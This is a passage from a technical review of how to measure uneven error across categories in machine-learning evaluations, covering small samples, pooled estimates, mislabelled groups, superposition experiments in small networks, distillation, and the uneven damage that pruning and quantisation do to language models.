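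Small samples most affect measures that become undefined or infinite when a category has no errors. A category with a true error rate of 5% and 50 items has about an 8% chance of showing no errors. With 20 such categories, at least one would show no errors in about 80% of tests, making the max/min ratio undefined and the mean log deviation infinite.

### The worst of many groups

The highest measured error among categories is usually inflated by chance. In the old version's test, every category has a true error of 13%. With 100 items per category, the worst of the 20 categories would show an error of about 20%, and the worst of 1,000 would show about 25%.

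Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, and medical researchers encounter it when they look for the patients a drug helps most. If several groups tie for the largest true effect, the usual 95% lower bound for the group with the largest estimate is correct less than 95% of the time. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) gives the probability that the bound is correct as 0.95^m for m tied groups, or 36% for 20 groups.

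*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) estimates the effect of luck by repeatedly adding random noise to the results and picking the winner again each time. The winners' noise is positive on average, because groups with large positive noise are more likely to be picked. The method subtracts both this average and the average noise of the group first selected from the original estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that such corrections are expected to make the estimate more variable. Testing 20 new items is a simpler way to check a suspected abandoned category.

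Very small groups can entirely determine a worst-group gap. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested models on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records. The test data had 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's gap in error rates between groups was 1.000, the largest possible, but 0.296 without the groups of fewer than 30 people. For another model, a method meant to equalise the share of each group labelled as likely to reoffend seemed to widen the gap from 0.545 to 0.714, but among the larger groups the gap narrowed from 0.385 to 0.187.

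Setting those eight people aside gives a steadier number, but then nobody checks how the model treats people like them, which is why Lum and colleagues object to the practice. An alternative is to keep every group and use limits that hold for all of them at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) does this and can flag, for instance, each group whose error exceeds a target by more than five points. But it relies on the bootstrap, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes as unreliable for extremely small samples.

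Some gaps are too large to be explained by chance. Bissoto and colleagues found 15 subgroups in chest X-rays, each with between 223 and 4,354 images. In 11 of them, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the rest of the data. The largest difference was 26 points, whereas chance typically accounts for two or three points in a group of 223 images.

### Borrowing from other categories

Another way to handle small categories is to let the rest of the test inform each estimate. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a method from government surveys, where statisticians need figures for small districts. The pooled estimate for a category is

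γ × (its own measured score) + (1 − γ) × (the score predicted from the other categories),

with γ = σ²/(σ² + d). Here σ² is the true variance of the categories around their predictions, and d is the sampling variance of the category's own score. A category with few items has a large d, so its estimate moves most of the way to the prediction.

One simulation used phi-4, a Microsoft language model whose results on all 9,324 questions of a benchmark were already known. It sampled a tenth of the questions, about 27 for each of 34 task types, and estimated the model's accuracy on each type. The typical error was 8.2 points when each estimate used only that type's own questions. Pooling across task types barely helped by itself. Adding the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and grouping related task types, reduced the error to 5.9 points.

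The same formula can hide a category on which the model usually fails. The model with 1,000 categories errs on 8% of items in all but one category and on 90% in the last. The true variance in error rates across categories is only 0.00067, because nearly all the categories are alike. With 20 items, the sampling variance for the bad category is 0.0045, so γ is 0.13 and the pooled estimate of its error is about 19%. A reader would think the category was only slightly weak. Predictions from earlier models would not help if those models handled the category well.

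Pooled estimates also make a profile look too even. If every category has the same γ, the standard deviation of the pooled estimates is √γ times the true one, so at γ = 0.5 it is 29% too small. Pooling is useful for estimating moderate differences, but raw error counts are better for finding lost categories.

Some newer methods reduce this problem. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) estimates school test results for small groups, such as Pacific Islander students, who average about two per state in its simulations. It adjusts how much each group borrows, and often widens the interval when it is unclear whether the groups are alike. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, consider the case where an automated judge has scored every answer and people have checked a few. Their method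 uses the other tasks to learn how the judge's scores relate to human ones, then corrects the result with the task's own human labels, which keeps the estimate valid even if the tasks differ. They prove that with large samples, this improves on the best existing method only if the relation between the two sets of scores is nonlinear.

### When the category labels are wrong

Testing more items doesn't help if the tester has put them in the wrong categories, because random mislabelling works like a partial merger of categories. Suppose 20% of the items labelled as belonging to the new version's abandoned category really come from the other 19. The measured error for that category would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 8%, or about 74%, which is below the 81% threshold for being near the baseline.

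Mislabelling is common in medicine because patient records often lack reliable information on race. Researchers can use surname and neighbourhood to estimate each patient's probability of belonging to each group, then weight the patient's results by these probabilities. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, show that the resulting bias depends on how errors in the probabilities relate to the model's errors, so it can be positive or negative. In their simulations, larger samples reduced the sampling error but not the bias. With samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people, sampling error was the bigger problem in most cases, and they expect this to hold for small groups.

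The probabilities are also least accurate for some of the smallest groups. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, they score between 0.93 and 0.95 for the four largest racial and ethnic groups in the United States, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest reporting a range of results under different assumptions about the mistakes in these probabilities, and did so for a model that predicts osteoporosis, using data from 100,000 Medicare patients. If the estimated group shares were off by 20% and the mistakes were fully correlated with the model's own, the ranges for the false positive rate overlapped for all four groups compared, but some differences between the groups remained if the mistakes were unrelated to the model's.

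## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

When a network is trained on synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the categories and generates the inputs, so the list of categories is complete, and the correct answers and the do-nothing baseline can be calculated. The experimenter can also generate as many test items as needed, so wrong labels and small samples are not a problem. If the network drops a category, the experimenter can see which one and check whether a given measure of spread would have revealed it.

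### More features than dimensions

A *feature* here is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers usually think of each feature as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A 50-dimensional space has only 50 directions at right angles to one another, so a network with 100 features to represent must either leave some out or let their directions overlap. This overlap is called *superposition*, and researchers have studied it in small networks since *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

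Overlap causes interference, because a reading of one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active at the same time. This matters less when features are rarely active. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. One feature can push the activity up and the other can push it down. They interfere only when both are active, and as that becomes rarer, a simple nonlinear rule can recover both almost perfectly. A purely linear rule always leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

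The survey also distinguishes storing features from computing with them. A layer might store 100 values in 50 dimensions but be unable to apply a function to each value with only 50 neurons.

### Squared error and higher powers

In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiment, a network had to compute *ReLU*, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, for each of its 100 inputs. Each input was zero 98% of the time and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1, so on average two were active at once. The network had 50 neurons, each of which applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs. One neuron can therefore compute the function perfectly for one input, so 50 neurons can do this for 50 of the 100 inputs.

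They trained the network to minimise the average of the error raised to a power, trying 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 as well as the usual 2, and repeated the training from ten random starting points. Whatever the training power, they then measured each feature's squared error on the inputs where that feature was positive, and calculated the CV of the 100 results.

With a power of 2, the CV was 0.999, close to the 1 expected when half the categories fail. With every higher power, the network learned all 100 features about equally well, and the CV was between 0.028 and 0.046. Changing the starting point changed the CV by at most 0.003.

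Higher powers discourage abandonment because they make one large error add much more to the loss than many small ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a single input is active with a value of 1. A network that ignores it makes one error of 1, which adds 1 to the loss at any power. A network that represents it through shared neurons might get that output right but push each of the other 99 outputs up by 0.11. With squared error, this adds 99 × 0.11², or 1.20, so ignoring the input gives a lower loss. With a power of 2.5, the loss from sharing drops to 0.40, and with a power of 4 it drops to 0.014, so a power only slightly above 2 can be enough to favour sharing. As the power grows without limit, minimising the loss comes to mean minimising the single largest error. This is similar to minimising worst-group error, except that the errors belong to individual outputs rather than whole categories.

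Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the CV because the average error varied so much between powers, but the standard deviation would have distinguished the squared-error network from the others just as easily. The standard deviation is about 0.167 when half the features have an error of 1/3 and half have none. For the other networks, it would be below 0.008 even if their average error were as high as 1/6. The CV is more useful for comparing networks trained with the higher powers, where a smaller standard deviation might only mean that all the errors were smaller.

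### What a low CV leaves out

The low CVs alone don't show that the networks learned anything. A network that always outputs zero would have the do-nothing error of 1/3 on every feature, and so a CV of 0, which is lower than that of any network in the experiment.

The size of the errors settles the question, because for every power above 2 the errors lay in a narrow band far below 1/3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also compared fourth-power losses. A network that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest would have a loss about 28 times that of the network trained with a power of 4. Adding a constant to the outputs for the ignored features, the best a network could do there without using the input, only reduced this to 26 times. A network that always output zero would fail on twice as many features, so its loss would be about 56 times that of the trained network. A random network's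 loss was also about 56 times as large.

They then examined how the network spread its errors evenly. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. The evenness therefore came from sharing neurons. The drawback was that the network limited interference by making every output too small, at about 81% of the correct value. The 50 features that the squared-error network had computed perfectly fell to that level, while the other 50 rose to it from zero.

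The usual measure, average squared error, favoured the network trained on squared error even though it had lost 50 of its 100 features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, repeated the experiment with inputs that were active 1% of the time. Averaged over all the outputs, including those that should have been zero, the squared error was 0.00083 for the networks trained on squared error and 0.00119 for those trained on the fourth power of the error.

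The table compares the two kinds of network with one that always outputs zero. The last row uses the figures for inputs active 1% of the time, and the other rows come from the original experiment.

| | Trained on squared error | Trained on fourth power | Always outputs zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| CV of the error profile | 0.999 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Fourth-power loss, relative to the second network | about 28 | 1 | about 56 |
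| Average squared error over all outputs | 0.00083 | 0.00119 | 0.00167 |

The last row also shows that the result depends heavily on which test items go into a category. Over all inputs, the network that learned every feature has an average error only 29% below that of a network that always outputs zero. Each feature is inactive most of the time, and its output should then be zero. The network that always outputs zero gets those cases exactly right, while sharing adds small errors to them. A tester who used all the inputs might conclude that the network had barely learned any of its 100 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested each feature only when it was active, which shows that the network handles them all fairly well.

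They also reported CVs for two other designs, without comparing loss levels. One, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, had a CV of 0.06. The other kept the original numbers of features and neurons but first compressed the inputs into 50 dimensions, and its CV was 0.20. They call these results indications of superposition, not confirmation, which seems right. A CV of 0.20 could mean that all 100 errors vary by about a fifth of their average. It could also mean that 99 features have an error of 0.11 and the network ignored the last one, leaving its error at 1/3.

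### Evenness in how a network allocates its space

The experiment by Borobia and colleagues was part of a larger project with 400 small networks, up to eight times as wide as the original. At every width, networks trained on squared error differed sharply from those trained on the fourth power of the error in their features' *leverage*, which is roughly the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself. Each feature's leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the total equals the number of dimensions, so with 100 features in 50 dimensions the average is 0.5. In networks with 50 neurons, leverage ranged from 0.48 to 0.52 (CV 0.017) with fourth-power training and from 0.009 to 0.994 (CV 0.87) with squared-error training.

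But untrained random directions also gave a fairly even allocation, with a CV of 0.09. An even allocation can also be useless. If a network assigns two features to each of 50 mutually perpendicular directions, every feature has a leverage of exactly 0.5 and the CV is 0, but nothing that reads the network's activity can tell the two features in a pair apart.

Borobia and colleagues warn against summarising leverage by its CV. The least interference that a linear reading can achieve depends on the sum of 1/leverage, which the features with the lowest leverage dominate. Suppose 99 features have a leverage of 0.505 and one has 0.005. The CV is 0.10, and the least possible interference is about three times what it would be if every feature had 0.5. If instead 99 features have 0.495 and one has 0.995, the CV is again 0.10, but the least possible interference is barely higher than in the equal case.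 Higher leverage is better, as with accuracy, so an abandoned feature has a low value, and the CV gives no special weight to low values.

They measured both numbers in published lists of feature directions from the language model Pythia-160m. As the lists grew from about 4,000 directions to 65,000, the CV of leverage rose from 0.28 to 0.47, while the interference, relative to its theoretical minimum, stayed between 1.067 and 1.075.

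### The dispute over the original network

The task with 100 features and 50 neurons comes from a 2025 paper by Dan Braun and colleagues. They trained a network on squared error, and it had a lower loss than a network that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. They took this as evidence that the trained network computed more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network had an extra connection that carried the inputs straight to the outputs, through random directions that overlapped slightly. As a result, a little of every input leaked into the other outputs. Algebraically, this is the same as training a network without the connection on the target

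y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M mixes small amounts of the other inputs into each answer. The network could therefore lower its loss by fitting the mixture, without getting any better at the 100 functions.

To test this, they removed M, and the advantage over the network with 50 perfect features disappeared. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss went straight back to that of a network that ignores half the features. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single runs without error bars, and that nobody has yet completely explained the trained network. A hand-built network based on M alone reproduced the general pattern but not the full improvement.

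A measure of spread would not have exposed the mistake. When Bhagat and colleagues reproduced the original network, it responded about equally strongly to all 100 features, so the evenness and the lower average loss would both have looked like success. The experiment with higher powers avoids the problem because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim left out the extra connection, which makes M zero. Under squared error their network then ignored half the features, as Bhagat and colleagues had found, and only the change of power altered that. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, including the one that the second paper overturned.)

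Squared error leads some networks, but not all, to give up features they have no spare neurons for. Shi and colleagues point out that networks which only have to store features and read them back will fit several features into shared dimensions under squared error. The outcome depends on the task and the design of the network as well as on the loss.

### What distillation may lose

In *distillation*, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers too readily assume a student has kept the teacher's abilities when its main score matches the teacher's. The paper asks developers to say which abilities matter for the intended use and to test those too.

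Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, try to predict the loss from the student's width, meaning the number of dimensions in its hidden layers. If each feature is inactive a fraction α of the time, they take the number of features that one dimension can hold to be

g(α) = 1 / [(1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α))].

This comes from *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering a signal that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. A student of width d can then hold d × g(α) features. They assume the student keeps the most important features and drops the rest, and that nothing later in the network can recover what the hidden layer has lost. The predicted loss is the total importance of the dropped features.

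They applied this to Pythia-410M, a language model with a width of 1,024. To count its features, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into many parts, each rarely active. At a middle layer they found 28,665 features that were inactive 99.24% of the time on average. That level of sparsity gives a capacity of about 27 features per dimension, so a student with a width of 128 could hold 3,446 features and would have to drop the other 25,219, or 88%. The predicted loss from dropping them is only 0.0795 on their scale of importance, because a few thousand features carry most of the total importance.

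Importance here is a feature's average squared activity, so a feature that is rarely active usually counts for little. This can almost hide the loss of a rare category, just as averaging over test items instead of categories can. The CV would mislead in a different way, because it can be lower for a student that drops more features. A student with a width of 1,024 should drop 1,097 features, which gives a CV of 5.0 if each dropped feature scores 1 and each kept feature scores 0. The 128-wide student should drop 23 times as many, but its CV would be 0.37, indicating a much more even profile.

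#### Predicted and observed losses

Sarkar and Deka used the formula to calculate the number of features that disappeared, 25,219. They did not check each feature individually, and they list that check as future work. The count of 28,665 also depends on their tools, since the autoencoder had 32,768 slots and could not have found more features than that.

Sarkar and Deka did observe the overall loss of five students, which fell from 1.320 per token at a width of 128 to 0.586 at 1,024, in the order the formula predicts. But the widest student was as wide as its teacher, and its predicted loss from dropped features was close to zero, so its loss of 0.586, nearly half that of the narrowest student, must have another cause. They treat this loss as a fixed baseline. When it is added to the predictions, a straight line relates predicted to observed losses almost perfectly (R² = 0.993). That isn't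 a demanding test, because there are only five points and their predicted and observed losses fall in the same order.

They also tested whether six broad concepts, such as a text being in French or about sports, could still be read from the students' activity. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier on a middle layer.

| Concept | Error with the teacher | Error with the 128-wide student |
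|---|---|---|
| Is a question | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Is French | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Contains code | 16.0% | 13.1% |
| About sports | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Legal text | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Medical text | 2.4% | 2.9% |

All six errors stayed far below the 50% expected from guessing. The teacher and student had the same mean error, 8.4%, and the CV fell from 1.11 for the teacher to 0.99 for the student, so by these summaries the student did as well as the teacher and slightly more evenly. However, the student's error for sports was more than two-thirds higher than the teacher's, although chance could account for some of that increase, with about 800 test texts per concept.

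Sarkar and Deka explain that hundreds of features support each broad concept, so enough of them survive for a classifier to recognise French even if many finer distinctions have gone. If so, testing the six concepts hides losses just as merging categories does. The result is also consistent with the student having dropped far fewer features than the formula predicts. In addition, a classifier may be able to read a concept that the model doesn't use. Shi and colleagues describe work showing that classifiers can read some combinations of features even from the activity of random networks.

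*What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that a student image classifier used fewer features per image than a model trained without a teacher, and that it suppressed rare features. The paper describes these features as less informative and their suppression as helpful. That may be true on average, but a feature can be rare because it identifies a rare category.

#### The accuracy figures

Sarkar and Deka first tested the formula on small networks with known features, and their paper reports the results inconsistently. The abstract gives a median prediction accuracy above 93%. The main text gives a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual losses, and a "MAPE" (mean absolute percentage error) of 93.9%. If that label is right, the predictions were off by an average of 94% of the true value. Sarkar and Deka may have mislabelled an accuracy as an error. The median accuracy and the MAPE could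 also both be right if most predictions were close and a few were far off, which can easily happen when the true loss is near zero.

The correlation doesn't resolve this, because predictions that were always twice the true value would also have a correlation of 1. It supports using the formula to rank students by their loss but not to predict its size. The paper also gives two figures for how much smaller the 128-wide student is than the teacher, 81 times in one place and 23 times in another. The parameter counts, 18 million and about 410 million, support the second figure.

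### Abandoned, shared or slow to learn

A feature with a high error may be one that the network has dropped, or one that it would learn with more training. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied this in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, using networks that store features and read them back. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features nevertheless split into two groups, one with directions of normal length and one whose directions had shrunk almost to nothing. The second group contained fewer features in wider networks and disappeared at a critical width.

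The split arises from a comparison of costs. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it causes interference, which also affects the other features but becomes weaker as the network widens. For E active features out of n, the two costs balance at a width of roughly

E × ln(n/E),

which for 50 active features out of 10,000 is about 265. When some features are more frequent than others, the rarest are the last that the network represents.

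Guo and colleagues count the represented features by squaring the sum of the squared lengths and dividing by the sum of the fourth powers of the lengths. This is Jain's fairness index of the squared lengths, multiplied by the number of features, n. A measure of spread detects abandoned features well here because it is computed from what each feature receives. Abandoned features receive almost nothing and the others receive nearly equal amounts, so the index is close to the share of features that the network has kept.

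They trained each network for 30,000 steps, and extending this to 50,000 did not change the results, so the missing features were not missing just because training was too short. The same is probably true of the features that the squared-error network ignored in the ReLU task. The arrangement that serves all 100 features has a higher average squared error, so further training on squared error would not favor it.

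*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that a short training run can mislead. One of its networks had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension. But when features were active only 1% of the time, about 82% of them seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 steps. After 8,000 steps none did, and the loss was close to zero. A rare feature appears in few training examples, so the network learns it slowly. A network with too few dimensions also fails to represent rare features first, so without longer training it is hard to tell whether the cause is too little training or too few dimensions.

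In this case, slow learning looked like features sharing dimensions. Features that share dimensions can in turn look as if the network has dropped them, as Bal found with 160 features in 20 dimensions. On a score for how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, all 160 got about 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.1 for counting as represented. By that score the network had dropped every feature, yet its loss was low. The features' directions were longer than those of features with their own dimension, and each one overlapped slightly with many others. A third network, with 32 features of decreasing importance and eight dimensions, really had dropped the ten least important features, whose directions had shrunk almost to zero.

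The distillation experiment leaves the question partly open. When Sarkar and Deka trained the 128-wide student for 40,000 steps instead of 30,000, its loss fell by another 2.8%. They also trained it from two different starting points and got losses within 0.24% of each other, which they take as confirmation that the limit is fixed. But two students equally far from convergence would also have similar losses. Tracking the error on individual features as training continues would be a better check, because it would show which errors keep falling and which stay at the do-nothing baseline.

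## Experiments on compressing and retraining larger models

Developers often compress a trained model to make it cheaper to run. *Pruning* sets some of its weights to zero, and *quantisation* stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16. A tester can compare the model's error in each category before and after compression. The original error shows how hard each category already was for the model, so the tester can tell how much error the compression added.

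### What pruned image classifiers lost

Researchers first noticed that compression reduces accuracy unevenly in image classifiers. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared pruned and unpruned networks class by class. Overall accuracy changed little, but it fell much more on a few classes than on the rest, and the networks' predictions tended to differ on unusual images.

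Blakeney, Huish and colleagues (2021), in *Simon Says*, proposed two measures of how pruning changes a model's errors. The first is how much the changes in false positives and false negatives vary between classes, and the second is how far those changes lean towards one of the two kinds of error. The first uses changes rather than error levels, so a class doesn't raise it just by having been hard before pruning. But it is zero if pruning harms every class equally.

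Later work found uneven losses in language models too. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier findings of losses on knowledge-heavy questions, long documents and languages with little training data. It also cites a test by Duan (2026) in which 7-bit quantisation degraded 18.7% of a small model's active features, even though the model predicted text slightly better overall.

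### A shared order for short answers

Testers can apply what they learn about one compression method to another only if the two destroy similar abilities. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight language models in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were compression methods that developers use. Two of these, Wanda and SparseGPT, prune models, and the third, GPTQ, quantises them. The models did 16 tasks, such as adding numbers and naming capital cities. For each task they chose among options, wrote the answer alone, put it in a short JSON (a data format) template, or wrote it twice.

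Wang and Bagci rescaled each accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and the undamaged model scores 1:

c = (accuracy − chance) / (undamaged accuracy − chance).

An abandoned category therefore has a c of about 0. They then fitted the formula

c ≈ exp(−n × h),

where h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of one task in one answer format.

Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order regardless of the type of damage. The median correlation was 0.90 between two kinds of random damage and 0.875 between compression and random damage. The order was also similar across models for the two pruning methods (0.92 and 0.93), but not for GPTQ (0.095, from only six pairs of models). The order was not consistent for long answers. Wang and Bagci compared four longer tasks, including writing code and solving maths problems step by step, in four models,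 and set a target of 75% agreement in advance. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%) kept roughly the same place in the order under noise and under pruning.

Tasks failed earlier when the undamaged model rated the right answer only slightly above the best wrong one. This margin explained 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks in the median model. Rare facts also disappeared first. Among capitals that the undamaged model knew, those that appeared more often with their country in a large collection of web text survived longer (correlation 0.42). A model can therefore still score fairly well in a category such as "geography" after losing most of the obscure answers.

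Wang and Bagci did not measure spread, but their formula shows how such a measure would behave. Under random damage, writing an answer twice was about eight times as fragile as choosing it, so n is set to 1 for choosing and 8 for writing twice. The share of skill lost is 1 − c.

| Strength of damage, h | Lost when choosing | Lost when writing twice | Gap | CV of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
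| 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 7 points | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 55% | 46 points | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 91% | 65 points | 0.56 |
| 1 | 63% | 100% | 37 points | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 100% | 5 points | 0.03 |

The fragilities are the same in every row, but as the damage grows, the CV falls steadily, while the gap rises and then falls. A comparison of a mild compression with a severe one on either measure would therefore mostly reflect the difference in their strength.

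Because the order is so stable, the fragilities can also be used to predict accuracy after compression. Wang and Bagci used four tasks to measure the strength of each compression, then predicted accuracy on the other twelve. The median error was 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 when they assumed that every ability lost the same share. Fragilities taken from other families of models worked almost as well. These errors are still too large to show that any single category is unharmed. Nothing they could measure without knowing the right answers reliably revealed the damage either, so someone still has to test the compressed model on labelled questions.

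Rescaling for chance also changed earlier findings. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of which tasks suffer most from damage, and nine shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format. In one, a model given longer inputs lost 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 20.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But guessing earns marks on MMLU. The model lost 70% of its above-chance score on MMLU and 48% on GSM8K.

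### Damage in nats per token

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*. They recorded how many nats per token compression added to each model's loss on reference answers in mathematics, code and question answering. A rise of one nat (about 1.44 bits) means that the model gives each token of the reference answer, on average, a probability about 2.7 times lower than before.

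The tasks most harmed by pruning varied across the experiments. Of all the tasks, question answering suffered least in the Qwen3 models under moderate pruning, but most in the Gemma-3 models under the mildest pruning. The table shows four models after pruning removed 30% of their weights. The last three columns are calculated from the published changes.

| Model | Maths | Code | Question answering | Standard deviation | CV | Largest rise |
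|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.49 | +0.56 | −0.26 | 0.37 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.24 | +0.19 | −0.51 | 0.34 | −12.8 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +4.04 | +4.69 | +3.59 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 4.69 |
| OLMo-3-32B | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The CV is useless here. Its absolute value is smallest for Gemma-3-27B, which pruning severely damaged, and larger for OLMo-3-32B, whose changes are about the size of the measurement noise. The two small Qwen3 models have similar patterns of change, but their CVs are 1.41 and −12.8 because the second model's mean change is close to zero. The standard deviation works better, but it is only slightly higher for Gemma-3-27B than for Qwen3-0.6B, whereas the largest rise separates all four models.

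Cheng and colleagues report each capability separately and use no measure of spread. When a user needs several capabilities at once, their rule is to choose the compression method whose largest predicted rise in loss is smallest. The negative numbers also need some caution, because in four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B the loss on question answering fell, but the models did not answer more questions correctly than before.

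For mathematics and code, damage from pruning followed a simple curve:

rise in loss = A × (share of weights removed / 0.3)^γ,

where A depends on the model. The fitted γ was 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for code. Doubling the share of weights removed therefore multiplies the damage by about 13 in mathematics and 8 in code, so a model that seems unharmed by light pruning may be close to collapse. Question answering followed no such curve. Quantisation had a cliff instead of a curve. At 8 and 6 bits the losses stayed within 0.01 nats of the original, while at 3 bits 12 of 14 models collapsed.

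These results conflict with the shared order less than they seem to. Wang and Bagci limit their claim to short answers, whereas many of the reference answers here are worked solutions or whole functions. The pruning method also matters, because Cheng and colleagues mostly removed the smallest weights, which is a cruder method than Wanda. With 70% of the weights removed, one Gemma model's loss on mathematics rose by 20.6 nats under their method and by 2.1 nats under Wanda.

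They also retrained small models on answers written by a larger one. With the amount of training held fixed, repeating a small set of examples about twelve times raised the loss on question answering by 0.29, 2.55 and 4.85 nats in three students of increasing size. With nine times as many distinct examples, the loss instead fell by about one nat in each. On two other question-answering datasets, retraining still made the students worse, though less so with the extra examples. A single entry for "question answering" would therefore have depended on which dataset they chose.

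A small model's tolerance for compression also does not carry over to a larger one. Gupta and colleagues disabled the parts of six models that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, and compared the models at the same direct damage of 0.5 in raw output score. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network compensated for all of the damage. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained. This is one narrow task, and larger models may take less damage in the first place. Cheng and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation generally hurt small models more than large ones. But pruning 30% of the weights raised the maths loss of Gemma-3-27B by 4.04 nats, compared with 0.68 for the 12-billion-parameter version.

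### A more even profile after pruning

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 35 versions of six models on ten benchmarks, grouped by the abilities they require. They report *retention*, the compressed model's score divided by the original's, but no measure of spread. One of the benchmarks, ToMBench, tests whether a model understands what people believe, want and feel. It gives accuracies for six abilities in the same unit, so a reader can compute an error profile.

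The table does this for Llama-3.1-70B before and after pruning that zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights.

| | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 14.6% | 48.3% |
| Desire | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Emotion | 24.2% | 34.7% |
| Intention | 18.3% | 37.1% |
| Knowledge | 49.3% | 57.8% |
| Non-literal communication | 23.6% | 29.6% |
| **Mean error** | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| **CV** | 0.43 | 0.23 |
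| **Gini coefficient** | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| **Worst-group gap** | 34.7 points | 28.2 points |
| **Standard deviation** | 12.2 points | 9.3 points |

All four measures of spread indicate that pruning made the model more even, but this happened because its best ability got much worse. The error on questions about belief more than tripled, rising by 33.7 points, while the error on questions about desire stayed the same. Relative and absolute measures of spread both fall, so neither kind reveals this unintended levelling down, but the list of changes in error does.

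A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, fared worse. The same pruning raised its mean error from 40% to 66%, while its CV fell from 0.23 to 0.08. Its accuracy on the knowledge questions dropped from 44.3% to 26.4%, so it retained 60% of its original accuracy. This figure understates the loss if guessing would get a quarter of the answers right, because the model then kept only 7% of its advantage over guessing.

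Each of the six abilities is an average over narrower skills. Within non-literal communication, the pruned models retained an average of 94% of their original score on white lies but only 62% on irony and sarcasm. Retention reached 162% on questions linking knowledge and pretend play, but Ning and colleagues warn against reading this as a general improvement in social understanding.

Quantisation was much gentler. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.1-70B stayed within three points of its original accuracy on all six abilities.

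### Losing the format and keeping the content

A compressed model may retain an answer but fail to write it in the format the scoring program expects. The program then records an error, and the model may appear to have lost its ability in that category when it has lost only the ability to format its answers.

Ning and colleagues scored GSM8K in two ways. Strict scoring accepts a number only if it follows a set phrase that marks the final answer, while flexible scoring looks for a number more widely in the output. The table shows accuracy before and after compression.

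| Model and method | Strict, before | Strict, after | Flexible, before | Flexible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPTQ | 27.7% | 14.7% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, AWQ | 11.9% | 2.2% | 59.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pruned | 33.5% | 40.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | 79.9% | 10.8% | 84.5% | 11.7% |

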